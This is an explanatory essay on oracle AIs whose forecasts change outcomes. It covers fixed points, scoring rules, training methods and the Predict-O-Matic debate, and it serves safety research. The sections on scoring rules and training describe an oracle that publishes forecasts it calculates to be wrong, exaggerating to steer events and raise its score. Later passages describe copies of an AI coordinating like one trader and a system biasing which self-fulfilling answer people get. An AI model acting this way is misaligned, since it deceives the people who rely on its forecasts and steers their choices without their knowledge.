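Suppose the newspaper prints 50% and learns that runs then happen 47.6% of the time. It prints 47.6% next, which lowers the true figure to 44.6%. Repeating this gives 41.0%, then 36.7%. After ten rounds the forecast is 11.6%, and further rounds bring it closer to 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70% instead, its forecast rises to 88.0% after ten rounds and continues toward 90%.

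The slope of f at each fixed point explains this. If a forecast misses a fixed point by a small amount, the next forecast misses it by about that amount times the slope. The slope is 0.4 at 10%, so an error of one percentage point shrinks to about 0.4 points and then to 0.16. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink more slowly. At 60% it is 1.225, so a one-point error grows to about 1.2 points and then to 1.5. The newspaper could keep printing 60% only if it started there and never made any error. A forecast of 60% is as accurate as the other two, but this method will practically never produce it.

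The starting points that lead to a given fixed point make up its *basin of attraction*. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024), which studies learning in repeated games, suggests treating the relative size of a basin as the likelihood that learning ends at its fixed point. For the bank, that gives a 60% chance of the low forecast and a 40% chance of the high one. This assumes that every starting point is equally likely, which is doubtful for a newspaper. If the newspaper starts from the historical frequency of bank runs, which is far below 60%, its forecast will always end at 10%.

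A later accident can matter as much as the starting forecast. Suppose the newspaper has settled at 10% when a false rumour leads it to print 65% once. The true figure is then 66%, and the forecasts climb to 90%, even if everyone forgets the rumour. If the rumour had led it to print 55%, the forecasts would have drifted back to 10%.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of repeated refitting *repeated risk minimisation*. When people react weakly enough (ρ below 1), it converges to the only stable point, so there is no choice to make. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the guarantee's conditions fails. The bank's depositors react too strongly for the guarantee to apply, but the procedure still converges from every starting point. A forecaster therefore can't use the guarantee to work out what will happen when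 there are several stable points.

With other audiences the procedure may never settle. If contrarians respond to a forecast of p by causing a run with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 30% leads to a true figure of 70%, which leads back to 30%, and the forecast keeps alternating even though 50% would have been accurate. Moving only halfway towards each true figure fixes this, since halfway from 30% to 70% is 50%. For the bank, half steps slow the forecast's movement but don't make 60% stable, because each step towards the true figure still leads away from 60%.

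Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system using a procedure like this one could be safer, because its predictions are honest and it doesn't optimise the choice of fixed point for any goal. The oracle treats the latest outcomes as fixed and fits its forecast to them, so it never compares the fixed points with one another. The one it reaches depends on contingent facts such as initialisation. This removes one source of bad choices, but the oracle can still reach a bad fixed point. For example, a newspaper whose forecast happens to start at 61% will still make a bank run probable.

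### Announcing only "run" or "no run"

The newspaper could print a sampled outcome instead of a probability. If readers react to "run" as they would to a forecast of 100%, and to "no run" as they would to 0%, then a run follows 94.6% of "run" announcements and 8.1% of "no run" announcements.

Under Deutsch's condition, the announcement "run" must be as frequent as actual runs. The formula for two outcomes gives

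q = 0.081 / (1 − 0.946 + 0.081) = 0.081 / 0.135 = 0.6

So the newspaper announces a run on 60% of days, and runs occur on 60% of days. The announcement is wrong on about 6.5% of days. "No run" fails 8.1% of the time and "run" only 5.4%, so "run" has to be announced one and a half times as often for the two kinds of failure to be equally common. The 60% figure is also one of the three accurate probabilities, but this is a coincidence that occurs because the other two, 10% and 90%, add up to 100%.

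Postselection weights each guess by the chance that it comes true. If the oracle guesses "run" half the time, "run" makes up 0.946 / (0.946 + 0.919), or about 51%, of the trials that remain after the failures are discarded. If it guesses "run" 10% of the time, the share is 10.3%. Discarding the failures barely changes the shares because the two announcements come true almost equally often. Deutsch's condition gives "run" a 60% chance however often the oracle would have guessed it.

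Sampling also removes the choice between several accurate answers. The true frequency of runs is an average of 94.6% and 8.1%, weighted by how often the newspaper makes each announcement. The graph of that average is a straight line, so it crosses the diagonal only once unless readers always do as announced. If the newspaper publishes a probability instead, the graph can curve, because readers' reaction to 60% may not be a blend of their reactions to 0% and 100%.

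The same holds for longer lists of outcomes. If at least one outcome can happen whatever the oracle announces, only one set of frequencies is consistent. Ties arise when the outcomes fall into separate groups, so that an announcement from one group never leads to an outcome in another.

### Deutsch's rule for ties

Multiple fixed points are a problem for Deutsch because a law of physics should determine what happens. When a bit goes round a time loop unchanged, for example, nothing before the loop determines its distribution. Deutsch calls the missing information "supplementary data" and proposes that it always takes the state of greatest entropy compatible with what came before.

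Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits of entropy, a fair coin has 1, and a fair choice among eight numbers has 3. The maximum-entropy rule therefore sets the unchanged bit to 0 or 1 with probability one half each. In the search loop with two solutions, 2 and 5, it gives each solution a probability of one half.

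Deutsch bases the rule on his evolutionary principle, which forbids knowledge that appears from nowhere. Since physics has no measure of knowledge, he uses information as a substitute and argues that a loop with no independent information probably contains no independent knowledge.

In some cases, Deutsch's rule of choosing the mixture with the greatest entropy works as he hoped. Suppose a loop acts on the numbers 0 to 7, leaving 5 unchanged and moving the other seven round in a cycle. If the loop had to have one definite history, it could contain only 5, and a user could learn this number without doing any work to find it. Deutsch's condition also allows an equal mixture of the other seven numbers, or any combination of that mixture with 5. The mixture with the greatest entropy gives all eight numbers a probability of 1/8, so the user gets a random number and learns nothing. But the search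 loop with a single solution has only one consistent state, so the rule can't stop it from delivering the solution. Deutsch acknowledges this case and suggests noise inside the loop as a possible remedy.

Critics object that he added the rule by hand. Lloyd and colleagues point out that he postulates it separately from the consistency condition, and they see it as an advantage of postselected loops that they need no such rule. DeJonghe, Frey and Imbo (2009), in *Discontinuous quantum evolutions in the presence of closed timelike curves*, find no obvious physical principle for choosing among consistent states. They mention the physicist David Politzer's suggestion that a *minimum*-entropy rule would be equally valid. But that rule often leaves a tie too. For the unchanged bit, a definite 0 and a definite 1 both have zero entropy.

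DeJonghe and colleagues prove that maximum entropy always selects a single distribution, although Bacon suspected that it could also leave ties. If two different consistent distributions shared the highest entropy, their average would also be consistent and would have higher entropy than either, so neither could have had the highest. Bacon's alternative is to treat the choice as a free initial condition, which a future theory of quantum gravity might explain.

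Ralph and Myers (2010), in *Information Flow of quantum states interacting with closed timelike curves*, try to derive the rule from physics. They unroll the loop into the endless chain of identical interactions that the traveller would experience. Any real interaction is slightly noisy, and when several states are consistent, information can circulate in the loop for an arbitrarily long time, so even the faintest noise has time to take full effect. They argue that this noise always drives the loop to the state of maximum entropy. *Ralph's equivalent circuit model, revised Deutsch's maximum entropy rule* (2017) gives counterexamples in which the chain settles on a different state.

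The search loop with two solutions shows that even uniform noise can favour one solution over the other. Suppose that, on each pass, there is a tiny chance that a random number from 0 to 7 replaces the number in the loop. The loop then spends 5/8 of its time on 2 and 3/8 on 5. Deutsch's averaging procedure gave the same shares from a uniform start, whereas the maximum-entropy rule gives equal shares. How noise breaks the tie depends on the paths into each solution.

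The same applies to an oracle whose readers almost always obey it. If they always did as announced, the maximum-entropy rule would select 50%. But if "run" fails once in 1,000 days and "no run" fails three times, 75% is the only consistent frequency, whatever the selection rule. DeJonghe and colleagues find the same sensitivity in quantum loops. In one example, a wide range of states is consistent for a particular input. An arbitrarily small change in that input leaves only an even mixture, and a different small change leaves only a definite 0. Whichever state a selection rule chooses for the original input, at least one of these small changes must make the result jump. Among the simple operations on three quantum bits that they analysed, almost half produced such jumps in what comes out of the loop.

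Often several published probabilities would each prove accurate, and a forecaster could choose among them with Deutsch's maximum-entropy rule. A forecast of 60% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, against 0.47 for both 10% and 90%, so the rule selects 60%, the only one of the three that is unstable under repeated announcement. A minimum-entropy rule would leave a tie between 10% and 90%. The proof that maximum entropy never leaves a tie doesn't apply here, because the average of two accurate probabilities needn't be accurate. The average of 10% and 90% is 50%, but the true figure after a forecast of 50% is 47.6%. With another audience, 30% and 70% might be the only accurate forecasts, and the rule couldn't choose between them because they have the same entropy.

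### Learning from outcomes the oracle influenced

An oracle can also arrive at a fixed point without anybody choosing a rule for selecting one. Suppose a music site predicts which of two songs, A or B, will top the chart each day. It announces a song at random, using the frequencies it has learned from past charts, and does not account for the effect of its announcements. Announcing A makes A win 99% of the time, and announcing B makes B win every time.

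Announcements of B always come true, while announcements of A come true 99% of the time. If the site announces A with frequency p, A therefore wins with frequency 0.99p. Whenever the site's estimate of that frequency is above zero, the charts show slightly fewer wins for A than it predicted, and it lowers the estimate. As long as the site didn't rule out any range of frequencies at the start, it ends up announcing B practically every day.

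Deutsch's condition gives the same result, because it also requires p = 0.99p. Postselection hardly distinguishes between the songs, because it applies the 1% disadvantage only once, while the learning site applies it repeatedly. If the initial guess is even, A makes up 0.99 / 1.99, or 49.7%, of the surviving runs.

How long B takes to displace A depends on how the site learns. If it retrains in rounds, each time on a large batch of new charts only, the frequency of A falls by 1% per round and halves in 69 rounds. If it averages over all past charts, each new day gets less weight than the one before. After n days, the expected frequency of A is proportional to n^(−0.01), so halving it takes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as many days. B would still displace A in theory, but in practice such a site would go on announcing both songs, in proportions set by its initial estimates and its first few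 charts.

If both announcements always came true, only those early influences would matter. Each win for A makes the site announce A more often, which produces more wins for A. Mathematicians call this process *Pólya's urn*. The frequency of A eventually settles, but if the site initially considers all frequencies equally likely, the final frequency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the site starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen nine wins for A and one for B, the final frequency of A averages 90%. The site will then have excellent evidence for its forecasts, even though the difference in wins did not come from the songs themselves.

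A newspaper that learned the frequency of bank runs in this way would approach 60%, the value from Deutsch's condition. If it averaged over its whole history, the total number of days would have to grow about 170-fold each time the expected gap from 60% halved.

A second kind of learner publishes a number rather than a sampled outcome. Suppose it predicts a quantity between −5 and 5, starts with a random number in that range, and then announces the average of all the outcomes it has seen. Its loss is the squared difference between the announcement and the outcome. The average outcome after an announcement x is 2x + 2 for x up to −1 and x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. As x increases beyond 1, the average outcome rises, levels off and then falls, and it equals x at x = 4.

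The two fixed points are −2 and 4. Outcomes scatter more widely around 4, so the average loss is 16 there and 1 at −2. But the slope at −2 is 2, so small errors grow there, while the fixed point at 4 is stable.

In 1,000 simulated runs of 10,000 predictions each, 69.3% settled at 4, where the loss is 16. The other 30.7% fell to −5, the lowest number allowed, and stayed there. Announcing −5 leads to an average outcome of −8, so −5 isn't a fixed point and the loss is 9. Without the limit, the predictions would have fallen further. These shares are close to what the starting points imply, since 70% of the range from −5 to 5 lies above −2 and 30% lies below.

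The oracle in this simulation doesn't account for the effect of its predictions on outcomes, and it can't steer toward outcomes that are easier to predict. It never settled on the fixed point with the lower loss, and its average loss was lower in the early rounds than at the end. The data showed its errors, but each correction also changed the outcome. An oracle that ignores its own influence can therefore still make self-fulfilling predictions, and its predictions may be inaccurate.

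### How a predictor without a self-model can find fixed points

The simulated learner reached its fixed point by making thousands of announcements. A more capable predictor might do part of the search for a fixed point before it announces anything. Researchers on online forums have discussed this possibility using the *Predict-O-Matic*, an imaginary prediction machine from a story by AI safety researcher Abram Demski.

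John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, proposed that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat this device like any other object, not as itself. Maxwell compared it to a student of neuroscience, who has a brain but must learn how brains work from observation. He offered a prize for the best account of what could go wrong.

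Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. A predictor that contains both the machinery for making predictions and a separate description of that machinery stores the same information twice, so training would tend to merge the two. Maxwell answered that reusing the information doesn't require the machine to recognise itself as an entity. Lukas Finnveden instead objected that if the machine's predictions affect the outcomes used to evaluate it, training will select a version that happens to find fixed points, because that version will predict better. Finnveden agrees that this probably won't happen if people train the machine only on data it can't affect and then stop training.

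In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described several routes to a fixed point that don't require self-awareness.

The first needs only a predictor that people trust. Suppose machine A is forecasting the bank's future and has information that the newspaper will consult machine B, which has an excellent record. A generates a scenario in which B predicts 50%. It calculates that the probability of a run would then be 47.6%, which doesn't fit B's record, so it changes B's prediction to 47.6% and recalculates. If A keeps revising, it repeats the newspaper's procedure inside a single calculation, and B's prediction approaches 10%. B could be another company's product, or it could be A itself under a description that A doesn't recognise.

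Nested simulation can have the same effect. To predict what the newspaper will print, the machine simulates itself, and the simulated machine simulates another, until one of them runs out of computing power and its output is blank. If readers treat the blank output like a forecast of 0%, the machine one level up predicts 8.1%, the next 9.3% and the next 9.7%, approaching 10%. If they treat it like a forecast of 100%, the predictions are 94.6%, then 92.6%, approaching 90%. How readers treat the blank output would therefore decide which accurate forecast the newspaper prints.

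Ordinary use may be enough to lead a machine to a self-fulfilling prediction. Operators who don't trust an answer may ask the same question again, and by then the machine has data on how people reacted to its last answer. They may repeat this until the answer stops changing, and take that as a sign that the machine is right. Two machines with no knowledge of themselves could also reach a self-fulfilling prediction together, if each receives the other's predictions as news.

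Maxwell is less confident about the first route than about the general danger. When someone asked for details, he noticed that correcting B's prediction can make the rest of the story implausible, and correcting the rest can make the prediction wrong again, so the revisions might never reach a fixed point. A fixed point would still be among the most plausible stories, and a thorough search would tend to find one.

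He also describes a search that keeps a million draft stories at once, each with a different prediction by B, and drops those in which B turns out to be wrong. This amounts to postselection inside the machine's model. The choice would then depend on how plausible each prediction was at the outset and how reliably it comes true, not on its stability. Such a machine can end at 60% for the bank, which a machine that revises a single story can hardly ever do. So knowing that a predictor lacks a self-model isn't enough to tell which fixed point it will find, because that also depends on how it searches.

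In the comments on Maxwell's first post, Demski gives an example in which the audience helps select the prediction. A person often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next predictions are easier to follow. The predictions that work best as suggestions survive. This process is close to a search for a fixed point, though neither the person nor the machine is looking for one, and it favours predictions that this person finds easy to follow.

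Demski adds that if the machine can foresee some of this process, it will "jump ahead" and predict a later stage straight away. More of the convergence then happens inside the machine, and less of it through real events that people could observe and interrupt. He stresses that such a haphazard process gives much weaker guarantees than a deliberate search, and that a machine without such a search may go on making inconsistent predictions forever. A machine that deliberately searches for fixed points has what he calls "handles" on the world. Its design must then determine which self-fulfilling prediction it makes, even if only by a random draw.

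## Does rewarding accuracy produce predictions that come true?

Rewarding an oracle AI for accuracy produces accurate forecasts if those forecasts can't affect the outcome. If they can, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point, so an oracle that maximises its score will usually publish a number that is wrong by its own calculations.

### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster points that depend on the forecast and on what then happens. One intuitive rule awards the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, whatever anyone forecasts. An honest forecast of 30% earns 0.3 points if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, or 0.58 on average. A forecast of 0% earns more, averaging 0.7 points.

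A *proper scoring rule* is one under which an honest forecast has the highest expected score, as long as the forecast has no influence on the outcome. It is *strictly* proper if every other forecast scores worse. Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

- The **quadratic rule** awards twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. It is equivalent to penalising the squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score.
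- The **logarithmic rule** awards the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With the sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train large language models to predict text.

| Forecast, when the chance of rain is 30% | Tempting rule | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −∞ |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.765 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.611 |
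| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |

For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, the expected quadratic score of a forecast p is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The last part is a penalty for inaccuracy. The rest depends only on how predictable the event is, and ranges from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a certainty. A weather forecaster can't change q, so they can only minimise the penalty, by reporting p = q. A forecaster whose readers react to the forecast can also gain points by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

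The theory of scoring rules mostly assumes that a prediction can't influence the outcome it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

### The bank under two scoring rules

Suppose the newspaper's oracle knows the bank-run reaction function f and looks for the forecast with the best expected score.

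| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run after it | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 | −∞ |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.880 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | −∞ |

Under the quadratic rule, the highest-scoring forecast is 100%, although a forecast of 90% would be accurate. The 100% forecast is wrong by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers its score by 2 × 0.054², or about 0.006 points. But it also makes a run more likely, which raises the predictable part of the score from 0.820 to 0.898. Overall, the oracle scores 0.072 points more than it would by forecasting 90%.

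A forecast of 0% also scores higher than all three fixed points. It scores lower than 100% only because readers follow a forecast of 100% slightly more reliably. An oracle that started at 10% and made only small improvements would move down and stop at about 3%, where it would score 0.844 and runs would occur 8.2% of the time.

Under the logarithmic rule, predicting a run with complete certainty is too risky, because a single day without a run would bring an infinite penalty. The forecast with the best expected score is about 97.3%, which is still 3.6 percentage points higher than the actual probability of a run.

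Neither rule's performatively optimal forecast, the one that scores best once its own effect is counted, is accurate, although three accurate forecasts are available.

### One fixed point is not enough

Having only one fixed point doesn't remove the problem. In the town where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the only accurate forecast is 40%, which scores 0.52 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 0% scores 0.60, because it lowers the true figure to 20%, and no other forecast does better. Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is 17.6%, and the true figure is then 28.8%.

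Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw. Choose any fixed point p* strictly between 0 and 1, and consider readers who react as follows:

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*

The town is the case with p* = 0.4 and α = 0.5. If α were zero, readers would make every forecast come true. The expected score of a forecast p would then be the expected score the rule gives p when it is accurate, and under any strictly proper rule some forecast p′ would score higher than p*. If α is slightly above zero, only p* is accurate, but the expected score of p′ changes only slightly, so it is still higher than that of p*.

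To show how common this is, Oesterheld and colleagues write the score in a form that covers all proper rules. Let G(p) be the expected score of forecasting p when p is the true probability. For a strictly proper rule, the graph of G is bowl-shaped. Let g(p) be its slope. The expected score of publishing p is then

G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p)

This is the height of a tangent to the bowl. The tangent touches the bowl at p, and the formula gives its height at f(p). With f held constant, the highest tangent is the one that touches the bowl at the true probability, which is why honesty pays when forecasts have no influence. With a reaction function, changing p by a small amount changes the score at the rate

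g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p)

The first term rewards moving the forecast closer to the true figure. The second rewards moving the outcome in the direction that scores better.

The first term is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the second term is zero too. This requires either that readers don't react to small changes in the forecast there, or that G is flat there, which for the quadratic and logarithmic rules happens only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the probability of either happening at such a fixed point is zero if f is a smooth random function whose values and slopes have no preferred combination. The same holds for more than two outcomes. This assumption excludes cases where the forecast has no effect on the outcome, such as astronomers predicting the return of Halley's comet, and honesty remains optimal in those cases.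 The theorem doesn't show that the errors are large.

Their next result does limit the size of the errors. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms must cancel, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

The error equals the readers' sensitivity to the forecast times g/g′, the slope of G divided by its curvature. If the best forecast is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller than this but not larger. For the quadratic rule, g/g′ is p − ½, so the error is at most L/2, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. For the logarithmic rule, it is at most about 0.22L. Even if readers shift the outcome by only one percentage point for every ten points in the forecast, the bounds allow an error of five points under the quadratic rule, or about two under the logarithmic one.

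If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and dividing these limits by 1 − L gives upper limits on the best forecast's distance from it. The town's logarithmic forecast almost reaches both limits. It is 11 points too low and 22 points from the fixed point of 40%.

### Can a different rule fix this?

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. The error is proportional to g/g′, which equals 1/K for every p if g(p) = e^(Kp). For the town, K = 50 limits the error to one percentage point.

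However, this rule penalizes the same misreport very differently at different probabilities. With K = 50, the penalty for a small error is about 4,200 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that a model trained on such a rule might become much worse at predicting probabilities near one half. They also prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

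The exponential rule also gives higher scores to high probabilities than to low ones. If K is large enough to keep the error at the bank below one percentage point, the best-scoring forecast is 91.3%, which leads to a true probability of 90.8%. A mirror-image rule that favours low probabilities would make the best-scoring forecast close to 10%. Under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no event is either the highest or the lowest, so no such rule makes 60% the best of the bank's three fixed points.

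With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all readers with a given L. Forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Contour lines connect forecasts that would earn the same score if they were accurate. For any proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct readers who make a false report score better than an accurate one. When the forecaster shifts its report sideways along a contour, these readers' reactions move the outcome probabilities uphill, where accurate forecasts score higher, and the gain exceeds the penalty for inaccuracy. When L is small, the error that no rule can eliminate is proportional to L. The constant in their proof is only about 0.013, so the theorem doesn't show that the remaining error has to be large.

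In a related impossibility result, Boeken and colleagues prove that classical proper scoring rules generally fail even when a correct forecast is certain to exist. One of their remedies is to score the forecast by an unbiased estimate of the gap between it and the distribution it brings about, which removes the reward for predictable outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, such an estimate could use two independent outcomes, y and z, that follow the same forecast, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average of (p − y)(p − z) is (p − f(p))², so a forecaster penalised by this product does best at a fixed point, and all fixed points score equally. A single outcome isn't enough, because for any given p its expected score is linear in f(p). Two similar towns that receive the same forecast could supply a pair of outcomes, but an event that happens only once can't.

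### How large are the errors?

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic rule with linear reaction functions. For two outcomes, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and tried every position of the fixed point. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst error equaled the upper bound in their theorem. At steeper slopes it fell, because readers then come close to fulfilling any forecast, and because forecasts can't go below 0% or above 100%.

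Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random reaction functions for five outcomes. Each function consisted of five probability distributions, one for each outcome that the oracle might announce with certainty. Readers responded to a mixed forecast with the corresponding mixture of these distributions. They abandoned the search for the best forecast in the 52 cases where it took more than two minutes.

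In the other 948, the average error was 0.100, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the five probabilities. An oracle that put one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low would have an error of about this size. The median error was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The average distance from the best forecast to the fixed point was 0.152.

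A stronger reaction tended to produce a larger error, but the correlation was only about 0.31. The error correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from an even five-way split. This fits the theorem, because under the quadratic rule the slope of G is zero at an even split and grows with the distance from it.

Errors above 5% were therefore common in this setting. But drawing the five distributions independently gives the oracle strong influence, since announcing a different outcome can change everything that follows. The simulation shows how large the errors can be under such influence, but doesn't estimate how much influence real forecasts have.

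### Training that leads to fixed points

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, because if the distribution that results from the forecast is held fixed, only reporting that distribution gets the best expected score.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain the difference between stability and optimality using two games. In both, one player chooses the forecast p and the other chooses the outcome probabilities q, with q = f(p) as the best response to p. If they move simultaneously, they are in equilibrium only when p is a fixed point. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the response, it chooses the performatively optimal forecast.

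The formula for the score's rate of change shows how training can produce either result. Suppose the newspaper prints 95%, and runs then happen 92.8% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, the accuracy term is −0.09 and the influence term is +0.83. A training method that follows their sum pushes the forecast up towards 100%, while one that follows only the accuracy term brings it back down to 90%.

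Machine learning researchers call dropping the second term a *stopped gradient*. Ordinary training does this automatically. It records the outcome, treats it as a constant, and adjusts the forecast to score better on it. The calculation never includes the fact that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. Like repeated risk minimisation, which also holds the outcomes fixed while choosing the next forecast, such training ends at 10% or 90% for the bank, depending on where it begins. (Finding a stable point can still be very hard when many forecasts are linked.)

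Reinforcement learning can restore the influence term. The newspaper might print 90% on some days and 100% on others, then print whichever forecast scores better more often. The average scores are 0.820 and 0.892 respectively, so training moves the forecast to 100%. Nobody has to calculate how readers react, because the scores already include the effect of their reactions.

Treutlein and Hudson warn that selection among trained models can have the same effect. Suppose a company tries ten training procedures, all with stopped gradients, in ten similar cities. Nine forecasters settle at 10% or 90%, and a faulty one always predicts 100%. If the company keeps the forecaster with the best average score, it keeps the faulty one.

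In *no-regret learning*, the result depends on the definition of regret, which is how much better an alternative forecaster would have scored. Suppose the newspaper always prints 100%. A rival who forecast 94.6% for the same days would average 0.898, compared with the newspaper's 0.892. Oesterheld and colleagues define regret this way, scoring the rival on the outcomes that actually happened. They prove that a forecaster's average regret goes to zero if and only if its average error does, although its forecasts may keep moving among several fixed points. Another definition uses the score the rival would have received if the newspaper had printed the rival's forecast. Runs would then have happened on only 92.6% of days, and the rival would have averaged 0.862. By this definition the newspaper has zero regret, and it keeps printing 100%.

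Prediction markets weaken the reward for influence by dividing it among traders. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, the public sees an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and a proper scoring rule pays each trader. If a trader with 1% of the capital changes their forecast by 100 points, the public forecast moves by one point. The limit on that trader's error is therefore a hundredth of the limit for a lone forecaster, or about 0.6 percentage points for the bank under the quadratic rule. The market forecast is close to a fixed point when all traders are small, but one large trader can make it wrong even though the small traders are right. The result also assumes that traders act separately, so a hundred copies of one AI could behave like a single large trader if they coordinated their forecasts.

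### Do current training methods reward influence?

Most training of AI forecasters can't reward influence, because it uses questions whose outcomes are already settled. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on resolved questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned news articles into about 52,000 questions about events up to April 2025, because waiting for new events would make training too slow. *AlphaBet* (2026) repeated their method with questions whose recorded resolution dates run from August 2025 to February 2026. All three used reinforcement learning, which can in principle reward influence, but the reaction function is flat during training because the model's predictions can't change past events.

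The answers to past questions may already be in the model's training text, which encourages developers to move to live questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing forecasters on questions that were still open during training.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, went further and trained on questions whose answers were not yet known. Every evening their system issues questions about the next day, and the model searches the web and gives probabilities. A day later the system looks up what happened, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

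In this setup, the outcome can depend on the forecast only if somebody acts on the forecast in time. One sample question is about tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas, which no forecast will change. The same loop would reward forecasts for influencing the outcome if it included questions about share prices or bank runs, and traders or depositors read the answers before the outcome was known.

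How much training would reward influence also depends on what the algorithm compares. Chandak and colleagues draw several answers to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Han and colleagues also collect several answers per question and score them against the same outcome. If the public saw only an average of many such answers, each would have little effect on the outcome, and a more predictable outcome would raise all their scores. A comparison within the group would then mostly reward accuracy, as in a market of small traders. If the algorithm instead compared scores across days on which the public saw different forecasts, it would also reward influence.

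A model trained only on past data might still later choose forecasts for their influence on outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), which proposes making several predictors compete, lists ways this could happen unintentionally. The model might have learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score. On past data, this search finds the honest forecast. Once people read the forecasts and the model takes their reactions into account, the same search finds 97.3% for the bank under the logarithmic rule. Competition between companies could also favour forecasters with better track records, however they achieved them.

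Treutlein and Hudson describe a safer possibility. Influencing outcomes never improves a model's score on past data, so the model may learn only to match its forecast to its beliefs about the world. If those beliefs take the forecast into account, forecast and beliefs can agree only at a fixed point. Such a model can't be distinguished on past data from one that searches for the best score, because both give the same forecasts until someone reacts to them.

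Developers can't tell from overconfident forecasts alone which kind of model they have. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough rounds of outcome-based training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even for past events. An oracle that prints 100% when runs happen 94.6% of the time might have this fault, or it might be maximising its score. Developers could compare forecasts that people read with private forecasts on similar questions. General overconfidence would appear in both, while exaggeration that serves to influence outcomes would appear only in the forecasts that people read.

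## How could a self-consistent prediction do harm?

In an example from *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10% would discourage everyone enough to make 10% correct, while an answer of 90% would encourage them enough to make 90% correct. An answer of 80% would also be accurate, but only precariously. If the oracle answers 10%, its forecast will be accurate, but the founder will probably lose her company.

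Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the general problem: even a purely predictive AI could in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. The argument that this could do serious harm has four premises:

1. People act on an oracle's answers, and this changes events.
2. Several answers would be accurate once people had acted on them.
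3. Something other than accuracy settles which of these answers people get.
4. Whatever settles it need not favour outcomes that are good for people.

The argument doesn't require the oracle to have a goal or to give a wrong answer.

### From influence to choice

People clearly act on some forecasts, but a forecast that nobody reads changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too sweeping in treating all predictions about people as performative. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a prediction market's price becomes self-fulfilling only if people take it as a sign of informed consensus, and traders, journalists, donors and politicians then change their plans because of it. A price can also make the predicted outcome less likely, because supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may stay at home, and the other side may mobilise.

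People who push against a forecast in this way are like Palacio-Vera's hermits. If the reaction function has no jumps, the oracle has only one accurate answer it can give them. The second premise therefore holds for some questions that people can influence, such as the bank run, but not for all of them.

If an oracle must give one of several accurate answers, some other factor must determine which. In the bank example, that could be the starting forecast, a rumour or the scoring rule. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* warns that a capable system could learn to skew the selection rule towards outcomes it favours, such as worlds that are easier to predict. The oracle's operators could do the same. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that firms with influential enough predictions can steer populations towards outcomes that are more profitable for the firm.

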